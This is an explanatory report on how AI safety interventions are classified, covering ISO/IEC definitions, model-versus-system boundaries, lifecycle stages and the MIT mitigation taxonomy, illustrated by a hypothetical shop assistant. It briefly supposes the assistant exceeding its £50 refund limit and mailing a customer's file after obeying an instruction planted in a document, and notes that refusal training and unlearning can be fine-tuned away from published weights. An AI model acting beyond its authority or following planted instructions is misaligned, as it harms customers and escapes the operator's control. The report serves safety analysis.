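# Classifying AI safety interventions across the development and deployment lifecycle

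## What is being classified, and what a classification is for

AI safety interventions are actions that make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Some happen long before anyone uses the system, such as removing dangerous chemistry from a model's training text. Others happen while people use it, or after something has gone wrong. Developers, regulators and standards bodies write long lists of these actions, and people have sorted them by when they happen, by which part of the system they change, by how strongly an engineer should prefer them, and in several other ways. Many of these classifications come from safety engineering, which has a settled vocabulary. AI developers have borrowed that vocabulary loosely, so this report defines the terms first.

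### Harm, hazard, risk

The most convenient definitions are in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. A pharmacy chatbot that answers questions about medicines can illustrate all the definitions.

- *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A patient takes a double dose and ends up in hospital.
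- A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. Here it is the chatbot's tendency to state wrong doses with confidence.
- A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm: the chatbot gives a wrong dose to a patient who is about to take the tablets.
- *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so it depends on how often patients act on a wrong dose and how ill it makes them.
- An *intervention* (ISO/IEC's term is "risk reduction measure") is any action or means that eliminates hazards or reduces risks. The pharmacy makes the chatbot copy doses from an official list instead of composing them.
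- *Residual risk* is whatever remains afterwards. The official list may be out of date, or the patient may misread it.

ISO/IEC's examples of interventions include protective devices, but also training, supervision and the organisation of work, so an intervention need not be a technology. ISO/IEC also holds that every product keeps some residual risk. The aim is to reduce that risk to a tolerable level, which depends partly on society's current values.

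Other sources use the same words differently. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines a hazard as an event or activity, which merges the source of harm with the event it leads to. This definition works in conversation but is awkward for any scheme that sorts interventions by whether they act before or after the event.

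"Risk" has a second meaning. General management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, gives both definitions but uses the one about harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also use the harm definition in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and conclude from it that transferring or accepting a risk does not count as mitigating it. For example, a pharmacy that insures itself against lawsuits transfers a cost to its insurer but does not make its patients safer.

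"Harm" may be the least settled word. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe), finds it unclear which hazardous events a developer of the most advanced AI should identify. Safety engineers have mostly dealt with physical and environmental harm, and increasingly with some psychological harm. An AI system can also cost people money or treat them unfairly. The phrase "damage to property" covers only the first of these, and only if read broadly.

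### Model and system

The *model* is the trained network, and the *system* is the model with everything around it. In the pharmacy, the model writes the sentences, and the system also includes the chat window, the official list of doses and the pharmacist who takes over difficult questions.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, gathered 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms and 43 of an AI model, and found that the boundary between the two is poorly defined. Their own test is fairly clear. A component of the system belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model also includes the architecture, which determines how to compute with those parameters. By this test, the standing instructions that an operator writes for a chatbot and a database that the chatbot consults are not part of the model,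 but a small trained add-on that adjusts the main network's parameters is.

The border has practical consequences. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing the personal data used to train the model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the remedy applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model.

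Output filters are hard to place inside or outside the model. A filter that follows hand-written rules is clearly outside it, but a trained filter has its own parameters. In one table, Sun and colleagues count filters as part of an AI model in some cases, but later in the paper they call output filters system-level components. The neatest solution is probably to treat a trained filter as a second, smaller model inside the system. This fits their rule that trained parts form one model when they produce a single inference together and cannot do so separately.

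### An assistant with two hazards

Suppose a shop rents a model from a developer and uses it to run a general-purpose assistant that answers questions, reads files, sends mail and issues refunds. Most people would call the assistant an AI agent because it takes actions as well as producing text. The European Commission notes in its guidance on the EU's AI Act that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system.

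The assistant has two hazards. It might give someone serious help towards a weapon, say a biological one. It might also act beyond its authority: it refunds £900 where its limit is £50, or it mails a customer's file to a stranger because a document it read contained an instruction to do so. (These names are shorthand. Strictly, the help and the refund are hazardous events, and the hazards are the dangerous knowledge in the model and the reach of its tools.)

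The two hazards are a useful pair because they have little in common. Helping someone build a weapon requires a malicious user, but the model only has to produce text, so removing its mail and refund tools would not remove that hazard. A model can issue a wrongful refund without anyone acting maliciously, even if it knows no biology.

Ten interventions bear on this assistant, and they make good test items for any classification:

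1. *Filtering training data.* The developer removes dangerous material before training, so that the model has less chance to learn it.
2. *Checking the quality of fine-tuning data.* Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that adapts the model's behaviour. The developer looks for bad examples, such as a demonstration in which an agent pays a refund without checking the order.
3. *Training the model to refuse.* The model learns to decline dangerous requests, including disguised ones.
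4. *Adversarial testing before release.* Testers try to make the assistant misbehave. They rarely come away empty-handed: one initiative in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.
5. *Narrow tool permissions.* The refund tool rejects any sum above £50, whatever the model asks for.
6. *A classifier that blocks outputs.* A separate trained filter reads each answer and stops the ones that look dangerous.
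7. *Live monitoring with human review.* Software flags odd conversations and actions, and a person looks at them.
8. *Staged release.* A few hundred customers get the assistant first, and the rest wait.
9. *A shutdown and rollback plan.* Staff know who may switch the assistant off and how to restore the previous version.
10. *Instructions to users.* The shop tells its staff and customers what the assistant may do and what they should check.

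Two of these, testing and shutdown plans, fit the definition of an intervention somewhat loosely, because they lower risk only once someone acts on the test results or carries out the plan.

### What people want from a classification

The most obvious use of a classification is choosing measures. Someone with a hazard and a limited budget wants to know what to do first. A scheme helps if it links measures to hazards or ranks the measures, as ISO/IEC do when they put safe design ahead of guards, and guards ahead of information for users. Many lists do neither. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 documents that propose interventions, which it calls mitigations and defines in nearly the same way. Four of the 13 do not link interventions to particular risks, and the paper notes that this makes selection harder.

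A second use is finding gaps. If the shop relied only on filtered training data, refusal training and an output classifier tuned to weapons, sorting by hazard would show three defences against helping with weapons and very little against bad refunds. An empty category is only a reason to investigate, though. Saeri and colleagues found protections against conflicts of interest in just three of their 13 documents, and they caution that a rarely mentioned measure may or may not be neglected.

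A classification can also help assign responsibility. The shop cannot filter the training data, and the developer does not know the shop's refund limit. Sun and colleagues separate model from system for this reason, and they consider the distinction worth making only where it matches a real division of control between actors. They cite a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, in which the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. The court put the fault on the system rather than the underlying model, because components that the app's developers had added drew out the behaviour.

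Finally, regulators and customers want to compare organisations, but a shared vocabulary can mislead them. For example, they would learn almost nothing from counting "High" ratings across the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, because the rating has different consequences at each company. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, a "High" rating calls for security controls and safeguards at OpenAI and for further review and mitigations at Microsoft, while at Meta it means that the company does not release the model.

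Choosing measures requires fine categories tied to hazards, while comparing a dozen companies works better with a few coarse categories that every company can fill in the same way.

### Four tests

One test of a classification is whether it has a place for every item. Saeri and colleagues placed 815 of their 831 interventions (98%) but could not place the other 16, which included "avoiding hype" and "safety culture". However, they had repeatedly revised the categories to fit the documents these interventions came from, and new material is a harder test. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) labelled the responses described in 6,893 incident records, and 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, about 40%, fell in subcategories that had to be added.

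An item may need more than one label. The same researchers allowed up to five labels for each response. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding agents, also used several labels per incident, because many incidents involved more than one kind of failure, but it kept the categories themselves from overlapping. Overlapping categories are a defect of the scheme, whereas an item with two functions has both under any scheme. Staged release, for example, limits how many people a fault can reach and also gives the shop evidence about faults.

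**Do two people place it alike?** Raw agreement flatters a scheme, since two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. With four equally common categories, C is 0.25, so raters who agree on 70% of items score only 0.6.

Incidents can be labelled consistently. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a written rulebook to sort service failures into four root causes, and a second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. With so few incidents, the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) had a harder task, with 1,331 incidents involving children. On a random sample of 150, coders agreed acceptably about the kind of harm but only moderately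 about the kind of failure behind it. Agreement on the kind of failure fell below the conventional threshold of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, and the paper treats every finding that relies on those labels as provisional.

Neither team was classifying interventions, but it seems easier to agree on what happened than on why it happened, and sorting interventions by how they work is closer to asking why.

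**Does an intervention's place tell you anything else about it?** A useful place supports some further inference, such as who has to act or which other measures would fail at the same time. Alphabetical order passes the first three tests, because every intervention has exactly one undisputed first letter, but finding "staged release" under S supports no such inference. Broad categories also do badly on this test. Saeri and colleagues put 125 interventions, 15% of the total, under "risk management", a term that their 13 documents define inconsistently.

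The alphabet example also suggests why one scheme rarely passes all four tests. Informative categories usually depend on purpose or mechanism, and raters disagree about these because they require judgement. A category for leftovers gives every item a place, but that category is uninformative. Forcing each intervention into a single category hides the second function that some of them serve. Clear rules reduce the disagreement between raters, but staged release would still serve more than one function.

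### One tree or several attributes

Most published lists are trees. The first question splits the items into a few branches, the next question splits each branch, and every item ends on one leaf. The alternative is to ask several separate questions about every item and record all the answers. Librarians call this a faceted classification.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, works this way. It gives each incident one of four risk levels and classifies its cause by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These ten values (4 + 2 + 2 + 2) describe 32 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 2). A tree with the same distinctions would need 32 leaves and a fixed order of questions. If timing came first, intentional human acts would fall in two separate branches, and a reader interested in intent would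 have to gather them from both. RiskNet's annotators may also give an incident several subject tags.

The Bureau of Indian Standards document has a smaller example, a table that classifies AI in safety-related systems by how the system uses it and how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. Neither determines the other, since a familiar technique can have a critical role and a poorly understood one can be isolated from critical functions.

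If a classification tree splits first on "model or system", people might disagree about where to place the shop's output classifier. With separate attributes, that disagreement affects only one entry, and the shop can still record that the classifier acts during operation, that it mainly addresses help with weapons, and that the developer maintains it.

Classifying interventions by separate attributes has drawbacks. It doesn't produce a single list to put in a contract. The attributes may also be less independent than they look. Changes to the training data almost always happen before release, so the stage of the work and the part changed often give the same information. Rating several attributes also creates more chances to disagree. If two raters agree 90% of the time on each of four attributes, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all four for only about 66% of items.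 Even so, raters who disagree on one attribute can still use the other three, whereas raters who disagree at the first branch of a tree put the item in entirely different parts of the tree.

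## Sorting by lifecycle stage and by the part that is changed

Interventions can be sorted by when they happen. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), a vocabulary standard better known as ISO/IEC 22989, defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement and divides it into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. (Verification means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use.) For the shop with the refund assistant, inception is the decision to have an assistant. At re-evaluation, staff review six months of refunds and decide whether to keep, change or scrap it.

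### Stages and processes

A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2023), or ISO/IEC 5338, describes the work done in these stages. It has 33 processes, 17 of them technical. Because a process is a kind of work rather than a period of time, it can occur in several stages. For example, the developer gathers, labels and cleans data during development and again before every retraining. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data life cycle framework* (2023) follows data from acquisition to decommissioning, which is a good reason not to confine data controls to the start.

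ISO/IEC 5338 does not require the stages to follow a strict order. Stages can repeat, and they can overlap, as they do in software teams that develop and operate a product at the same time. A team that finds a fault during verification can go back to design. The order still reflects dependencies, since somebody has to build a function before anyone can verify it.

The same test can belong to two stages, depending on when it is run. ISO/IEC 5338 puts testing a model before deployment under verification and testing it after deployment under continuous validation. An example in the vocabulary standard shows continuous validation only for systems with continuous learning, which keep training during operation. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to other systems, because a model can go out of date without changing. Its inputs may change (data drift), or the desired output may change (concept drift). For example,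 if the shop shortens its refund period in March, an assistant that learned the old rule is wrong from that day on.

*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025), a report from a US think tank, divides the same lifecycle into seven stages: data collection and preprocessing, model architecture, model training and evaluation, model deployment, model application, user interaction, and ongoing monitoring and maintenance. Architecture and user interaction look more like parts of a product than periods of time. Because training and evaluation share a stage, adversarial testing would fall in the same stage as refusal training, whereas ISO/IEC's stages separate the two. Two companies that both report "training-stage safeguards" may therefore mean different things. The report has no retirement stage, and it groups its 39 mitigation strategies under only five of the seven stages,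 leaving out architecture and deployment.

### Matching the AI lifecycle to a safety lifecycle

Safety engineers use their own life cycle. In IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, its phases run from 1 (concept) to 16 (decommissioning or disposal). An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards document on AI and functional safety matches these phases to the processes of ISO/IEC 5338.

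The ISO/IEC 5338 life cycle is meant to organise work and give the parties a common language, while the IEC 61508 life cycle sets out what people must do in each phase for the system to reach a required level of safety. In IEC 61508, for instance, people analyse hazards and risks in phase 3, before they write the safety requirements. The corresponding process in ISO/IEC 5338, risk management, is ongoing and has no fixed place in the sequence.

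Four common families of intervention fit onto the two life cycles roughly as follows:

| Intervention | AI lifecycle stage | AI lifecycle process | Safety lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality controls | Design and development | AI data engineering | Software design and development |
| Architectural safeguards | Design and development | Architecture definition | Allocation of safety requirements; system design requirements |
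| Testing before deployment | Verification and validation | Verification; validation | Validation planning; system and overall safety validation |
| Monitoring in operation | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation | Operation; continuous validation | Operation, maintenance and repair; system safety validation |

An architectural safeguard is a component that checks or limits another component. The shop's £50 refund limit is a simple example. The Bureau of Indian Standards document describes a more general version, in which a non-AI safety function sets the acceptable range of outputs for each input. It also warns that crude limits can leave the AI component only imitating the limiter. A refund limit of £0, for example, would be safe but would make the assistant not worth buying.

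The last row of the table looks odd. Continuous validation means testing a model after deployment, but the annex matches it to system safety validation, which comes before installation in IEC 61508. The row for operation contains only the operation and maintenance processes. The match may still make sense, because both standards let people repeat a phase if they account for the effect on other phases, and continuous validation may just be validation repeated. Even so, someone using the annex as a checklist for a running system would not find continuous validation under operation, where they would expect it.

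### Three dates for one intervention

"Stage" is ambiguous in another way, because an intervention has at least three dates:

- The *design date* is when people decide on the measure and build it.
- The *application date* is when the measure acts on the data, the model or the system.
- The *effect date* is when it makes some harm less likely or less severe in practice.

A training data filter may take effect years after it is designed. The developer designs it before training and applies it while assembling the text. It takes effect when a user asks for help with a pathogen and the model lacks the information to give it.

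The output classifier shows why people disagree about stages. Engineers build and train it before release, but it acts on each answer during operation and immediately stops dangerous ones. It belongs with refusal training if interventions are sorted by design date, and with live monitoring if they are sorted by application date. Both placements are correct, but a list will look arbitrary unless it states which date it uses.

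The gap is wider for the rollback plan. Staff write and perhaps rehearse the plan before release but apply it only after something has gone wrong. It takes effect once the old version is running again, and by then the assistant may have paid out a few hundred bad refunds. If nothing goes wrong, the plan has only a design date, because it is never applied.

IEC 61508 separates planning a measure from carrying it out more clearly than the AI life cycle does. It has one phase for planning operation and maintenance (phase 6) and another for carrying them out (phase 14). Validation has a similar pair (7 and 13), and so does installation (8 and 12). The annex that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces maps both phases of each pair to the same AI process or processes. A rollback plan and a rollback in progress would therefore both count as "operation" or "maintenance", although an auditor would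 want to know which of the two an organization has.

Neither life cycle includes the effect date, which matters a great deal for monitoring. Suppose software flags a suspicious email at 2 a.m. and a reviewer opens the case at 9 a.m. The monitoring was working all night, but by the time the reviewer saw the flag, the customer's file had already gone to a stranger. Monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, so its value depends on whether its signals trigger a timely response, such as human review or a rollback (Ziosi et al.).

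The design date is the useful one for a work plan, because a classifier can't be built and trained during an attack. Finding out which interventions are protecting customers now requires the application date.

### Where the stages strain

A stage label assumes that the system is in one stage at a time. Suppose the developer releases a new version of its model every month. Version 5 is answering customers, version 6 is in training, and the shop is fine-tuning a copy of version 4 on its own refund records. The ISO/IEC process standard allows for this, since stages can repeat and separate organisations can own separate stages. But when the assistant passes its tests, the result applies only to the version tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns in its document that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because the system's behaviour moves away from what the testers examined.

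That document proposes planning for change during development. The developer writes a protocol for changing the model, lists the events that could trigger a change, and analyses the impact of each change on the setting in which the model works. After each round of development, the developer also performs regression validation, checking that the new version still does what the old one did. For a classification, the simplest fix is to attach the stage to a version instead of a product, using labels such as "adversarial testing, version 5, before release", which are clumsy but unambiguous.

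Internal use causes a different problem. Developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company before anyone outside can. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on public release, and some researchers suggest that companies may largely lack internal governance of these decisions. By ISO/IEC's list, a system that a company's staff rely on is presumably in operation. But if the company uses "deployment" to mean public release and schedules its output classifier and live monitoring for deployment, the system could run for months without either. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to borrow rules from fields such as nuclear reactor research and work with dangerous biological agents, where an accident can do serious damage long before there is a product to sell.

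Agents are even harder to classify by stage. ISO/IEC call training that continues during operation "continuous learning", but their list of stages has no name for a system that acts on the outside world while it is still being trained or tested. Suppose testers connect the shop's assistant to a working email account because a simulated one seems unrealistic, and it sends a real customer's file to a stranger. The stage list would place the assistant in verification and validation, although the harm to the customer is the same as if it had happened during operation.

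An agent needs tool permissions, live monitoring and an off switch before its first training run or test with real connections, so the operation stage is too late to add them. It is probably safer to tie these measures to what the agent can access than to its lifecycle stage.

### Sorting by the part changed

A classification can avoid dates by sorting interventions according to what they change. Ziosi and colleagues use four levels, in an order meant to echo the preference for inherently safe design in safety standards:

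- *Data.* These measures change what the model learns from. The main example is filtering the text used in pretraining, the first and largest round of training. Filtering is expensive and makes mistakes, and it is harder still because web text comes in many languages and because harmfulness depends on context. The evidence so far is uneven. Filtering may leave a model robustly ignorant of a complex scientific field, but it does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity.
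- *Model.* These measures change the network's behaviour after it has learned from the data. Refusal training is one. Another is machine unlearning, which tries to remove a capability that the model already has.
- *System.* Here the developer or operator leaves the trained network alone and adds monitors, filters and other controls around it.
- *Ecosystem.* The developer gives other people the information or tools to protect themselves and others. Examples include documentation of a model's limits and reports of serious incidents.

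The scheme sorts much of the ten-item test list well. Filtering pretraining data is a data measure, refusal training is a model measure, and tool permissions, live monitoring and the output classifier are system measures. The classifier is hard to date, but this no longer matters because it is an addition to the system regardless of when someone builds it.

Checking the quality of fine-tuning data is harder to classify, because the developer edits data to change how an already trained model behaves. Ziosi and colleagues discuss filtering pretraining data at the data level and the quality of human demonstrations at the model level, so this check could go at either level. Anyone using the scheme has to decide whether "the part changed" means the thing people edit or the thing whose behaviour they hope to improve.

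Activation steering is another borderline case. While the model generates an answer, an operator adjusts the network's internal activations to steer the answer away from harmful content. Ziosi and colleagues classify this at the system level, as a control that works without retraining. That fits Sun and colleagues' test, because steering leaves the trained parameters unchanged. But a reader who defines the model as the whole computation would classify it at the model level.

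Ziosi and colleagues discuss rollback at two levels. It is one of the responses that system monitoring can trigger, and at the ecosystem level, emergency rollback protocols would help turn incident reports into corrective action. Adversarial testing can't be sorted by the part it changes, because it changes none. The paper discusses it with model robustness, which in effect sorts it by the part that the testers examine. Staged release changes who can use the assistant, and the paper treats it as a deployment decision outside the four levels.

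### The examples in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists examples of safety mitigations without sorting them by level. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The list is in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the models that pose the largest risks.

Most of the list fits the four levels. Filtering and cleaning training data is a data measure, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests is a model measure, and monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs is a system measure. The two ecosystem measures are tools that other actors can use to reduce risk and techniques for making interactions among many agents safer, such as ways to identify which model is acting.

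Staged access does not fit any of the four levels, just as it did not fit for Ziosi and colleagues. The Code's examples include giving vetted users access first and initially withholding the model's parameters from public download. The Code also lists techniques that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, but a guarantee is evidence about the model and need not involve changing any part of it. It would be worth adding a fifth level for access, because decisions about access affect how useful the other measures are.

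The Code also includes duties that its list of examples leaves out. Ziosi and colleagues note that it requires developers to justify their decisions to deploy. A written justification, like a test result, lowers risk only if someone acts on it. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the Code and the AI Act together make the EU the main place where incident reporting is mandatory.

### Who can apply a measure, and who can remove it

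The part being changed usually determines who can change it. For example, the developer can change the pretraining data, and the shop can change the refund limit. ISO/IEC 5338 allows for such divisions, but a list of stages does not show them, because "design and development" covers both the developer's training run and the shop's work on its refund tool.

Someone other than the person who applied a measure may be able to remove it. The shop can switch off the output classifier if it runs the classifier on its own computers, but not if the developer runs it on the developer's servers, because the shop then receives only answers that have already passed through the classifier.

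Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters, as files that anyone can download) changes this division of power. Users can then run the model on their own machines, with whatever surrounding software they choose, without going through the developer.

| Part changed | Example | If the developer hosts the model | If the developer has published the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtered pretraining text | Stays; users can only supply the missing knowledge themselves | Stays with the model; a user can try to train the knowledge back in |
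| Model | Refusal training, unlearning | Stays; users may get round it with prompts | Stays at first; a user can also fine-tune it away |
| System | Output classifier, live monitoring | Stays while the developer runs it | A user can leave it out |
| Ecosystem | Incident reports, other people's defences | Does not depend on the user's copy | Does not depend on the user's copy, but the developer sees less misuse |
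| Access | Staged release | The developer can narrow access again | The developer cannot recall the copies |

System measures are the easiest to lose when users can download a model and run it themselves. The output classifier is a separate program, so users can leave it uninstalled rather than having to defeat it. The developer also loses live monitoring, because conversations on other people's computers never reach it. If the developer withdraws the files and publishes a safer version, anyone who kept the old files can go on using them.

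Model measures are built into the weights, which makes them look more secure than they are. Ziosi and colleagues report that unlearning suppresses harmful capabilities in most situations, but attackers can easily restore them with prompts or further fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune them privately and as often as they like. The paper warns that such fragile measures can create unjustified confidence and lead to release decisions that the evidence does not support. To address this problem, the Code of Practice asks that mitigations withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and that developers consider the form of release when choosing them.

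Filtering the training data has the best chance of remaining effective after a model's weights are published. A user who wants the missing knowledge has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more effort than reviving something the model already learned. How much more depends on the field, and the evidence that models continue to lack filtered knowledge in complex sciences is still described as emerging. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from supplying the knowledge in the prompt, for example by pasting in a textbook.

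Publishing the assistant's weights matters much more for weapons misuse than for bad refunds. A person who wants help with a weapon has every reason to remove the safeguards, so safeguards that users can remove offer little protection against that person. A shop that runs the downloaded model in-house could delete its own £50 refund limit, but the shop itself would lose the money.

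## Categories drawn from published lists and from reported incidents

One way to classify interventions is to collect them first and then group similar ones, rather than start from lifecycle stages or the parts of an AI system, which can be defined without consulting any interventions. Saeri and colleagues grouped interventions proposed in documents to produce the MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy. *When AI Fails, What Works?* extends that taxonomy with actions that journalists reported after AI incidents.

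### Building the MIT taxonomy

The 13 documents behind the taxonomy appeared between 2023 and 2025 and include government guidance, academic papers, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and a Californian bill. The team started from documents they already knew, followed up references, and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations, but did not search the literature systematically. Of the 831 interventions they extracted, 203 came from guidance on generative AI by NIST, the US standards institute, and 170 from a UK government paper, so two documents account for 45% of the items. Only ten came from the Californian bill.

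The team tried grouping the items in the first four documents by stage of risk management, by lifecycle stage, by who acts, by the risk in question, and by whether the item targets the technology or people's behaviour. They chose a combination of lifecycle stage and the split between technology and people because it fit the most items. They then changed the categories to fit the remaining items and tried the new version on another document. They did this three times. In an earlier version of the work, from July 2025, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that aiming for breadth made the taxonomy less coherent.

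The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 7 | 248 (30%) | Risk committees, whistleblower protection |
| Technical and security | 4 | 101 (12%) | Protecting model weights, filtering inputs and outputs |
| Operational process | 6 | 295 (36%) | Adversarial testing, staged deployment, rollback |
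| Transparency and accountability | 6 | 171 (21%) | Documentation, incident reporting |

These add up to the 815 items that the team could place. (The subcategory counts for transparency and accountability add up to 173, so the published table contains a small error somewhere.)

Some of the 16 leftover items are vague, such as "trustworthy AI practices", but others are specific. One is to design a model so that modifying it for malicious use takes too many resources, which would matter a great deal for a model with published weights. This item seems to belong under "model safety engineering", which includes protecting models against exploitation. Another item was presumably left over because it spans two subcategories, one covering auditing and adversarial testing and the other covering staged release.

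The largest subcategories are testing and auditing (127 items), risk management (125), data governance (57), monitoring after deployment (50) and risk disclosure (44). The smallest are conflict-of-interest protections and staged deployment (8 each), model alignment (9), whistleblower protection (10) and environmental impact (11). Saeri and colleagues write that each of these five makes up less than 1% of the items, but in their table only the two with eight items fall below 1%.

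The output classifier in the shop's refund assistant could go under either model safety engineering or content safety controls, because the taxonomy lists output filtering as an example of the first and content filtering as an example of the second. The £50 refund limit is harder to place because it restricts what the AI system itself may do, and no subcategory is devoted to that. Access management covers who may use an AI system and for what purposes. The closest subcategory is model safety engineering, whose examples include mechanisms for restricting capabilities, but the refund limit doesn't change the model.

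### Risk management, testing and auditing

The risk management category and the testing and auditing category each contain about 15% of all items, partly because their definitions are wide. The items under risk management include checking whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, carrying out a particular kind of hazard analysis, and updating the checks buyers make before purchasing generative AI. Different organisations would do these things, at different times and with different skills. Saeri and colleagues worry that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risks and claim that it practises risk management. They also cite a survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice in the survey.

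Some of the taxonomy's categories overlap. Risk management usually includes identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks, but the taxonomy has separate subcategories for safety decisions, risk disclosure and monitoring after deployment. Testing overlaps with risk management because assessing a risk often involves a test. It also overlaps with third-party access because outside researchers typically want access so they can run tests.

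The July version proposes dividing testing and auditing by whether they happen before or after deployment, whether insiders or outsiders do them, and whether they examine technical capabilities, compliance or effects on society. A tree would have to apply one of these divisions first, but all three could be separate attributes of the same test. For example, the shop's adversarial testing happens before release, may involve outsiders, and examines technical behaviour.

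How much the counts mean also depends on how broad the categories are. If testing and auditing were split into three equal parts, each would have about 42 items, and data governance would become the second-largest subcategory even though no one had proposed a new intervention. The number of documents that mention a category is somewhat more reliable, because a document that splits its advice into 200 items still counts only once. Risk management appears in all 13 documents and testing and auditing in 12, so people at least agree that something under each heading is worth doing.

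### Interventions without a stated risk

Saeri and colleagues report that many of the interventions do not specify a risk. Seven of the 13 documents link their interventions to risks explicitly, two mention risks in their descriptions, and four do neither. Those four supplied only 71 of the 831 items, so the documents explain only part of the problem. The team's form for extracting items had fields for an identifier, a name and a description, but none for the risk. If NIST's guidance ties an action to a risk and the action's name and description don't mention it, the database does not record the link.

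Someone could restore many of those links by going back to the documents, and Saeri and colleagues call mapping interventions to risks a critical next step. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the taxonomy, has since built a tool that could display such a map. The tool, described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026), lets a user choose a type of risk and see related risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. It does not include interventions, although the group is preparing three more datasets. Until interventions are added, the shop can look up "access management" and find 23 suggestions, but it has to work out which of them would prevent a bad refund.

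### Adding what people did after incidents

A list of proposals may leave out actions that people take in practice. To find these, *When AI Fails, What Works?* draws on 9,705 news articles from three public collections of AI incidents: the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, extracted the actions described in each article. It found actions in about 6,900 articles and none in the other 29%.

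The model then proposed categories for these actions in batches covering 2,000 incidents. The researchers compared its proposals with the MIT taxonomy by hand, set aside those that had no match, and grouped them into four new categories:

- *Corrective and restrictive actions* include withdrawing a feature or service, or pausing its use in a particular region or sector.
- *Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions* include lawsuits, injunctions, government investigations and new laws.
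- *Financial, economic and market controls* include compensation, taxes and bans on buying a product.
- *Avoidance and denial* covers organisations that reject responsibility or refuse to act.

These contain seven new subcategories. The researchers added two more to the existing categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support, which makes nine. The training and support subcategory would cover an AI literacy programme that was among MIT's 16 leftovers, although staff training seems out of place under "transparency and accountability". Finally, the model labelled the actions in 6,893 articles using the enlarged set of 32 subcategories. It assigned 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 per article.

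It is hard to judge how far to trust those labels. Saeri and colleagues had also planned to rely heavily on language models, but found that the models missed some interventions, merged others and occasionally made them up, so people checked every item. The researchers who produced the incident labels reviewed 300 randomly chosen articles and revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied with the results. They don't report an error rate, but they do report that the share of labels in each category varied by only 1–3% between versions of the instructions. This is evidence that the model is consistent, but not that its labels are correct.

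One likely source of error is that the model can record a company's description of its own diligence as an action the company took. In an example from the paper, the model extracted nine actions from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube's app for children. Several are clearly interventions, such as removing more than 50 channels, but one is an apology and another is YouTube's statement that it acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content.

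Repeated coverage of the same incident also distorts the counts. The AI Incident Database links up to 58 reports to a single incident, and the OECD's collection has a worse problem with duplicates. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's collection for US cases of chatbots responding badly to users at risk of self-harm, and found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, four individual cases remained. *When AI Fails, What Works?* describes no comparable step, so a widely reported lawsuit may have contributed dozens of labels.

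### The 67% claim

According to *When AI Fails, What Works?*, the new labels represent a 67% expansion of the original subcategories. The figure comes from dividing the labels in new subcategories by the labels in old ones:

9,629 / 14,365 = 0.67

The number of subcategories rose 39%, from 23 to 32. The new subcategories account for 40% of all labels (9,629 of 23,994).

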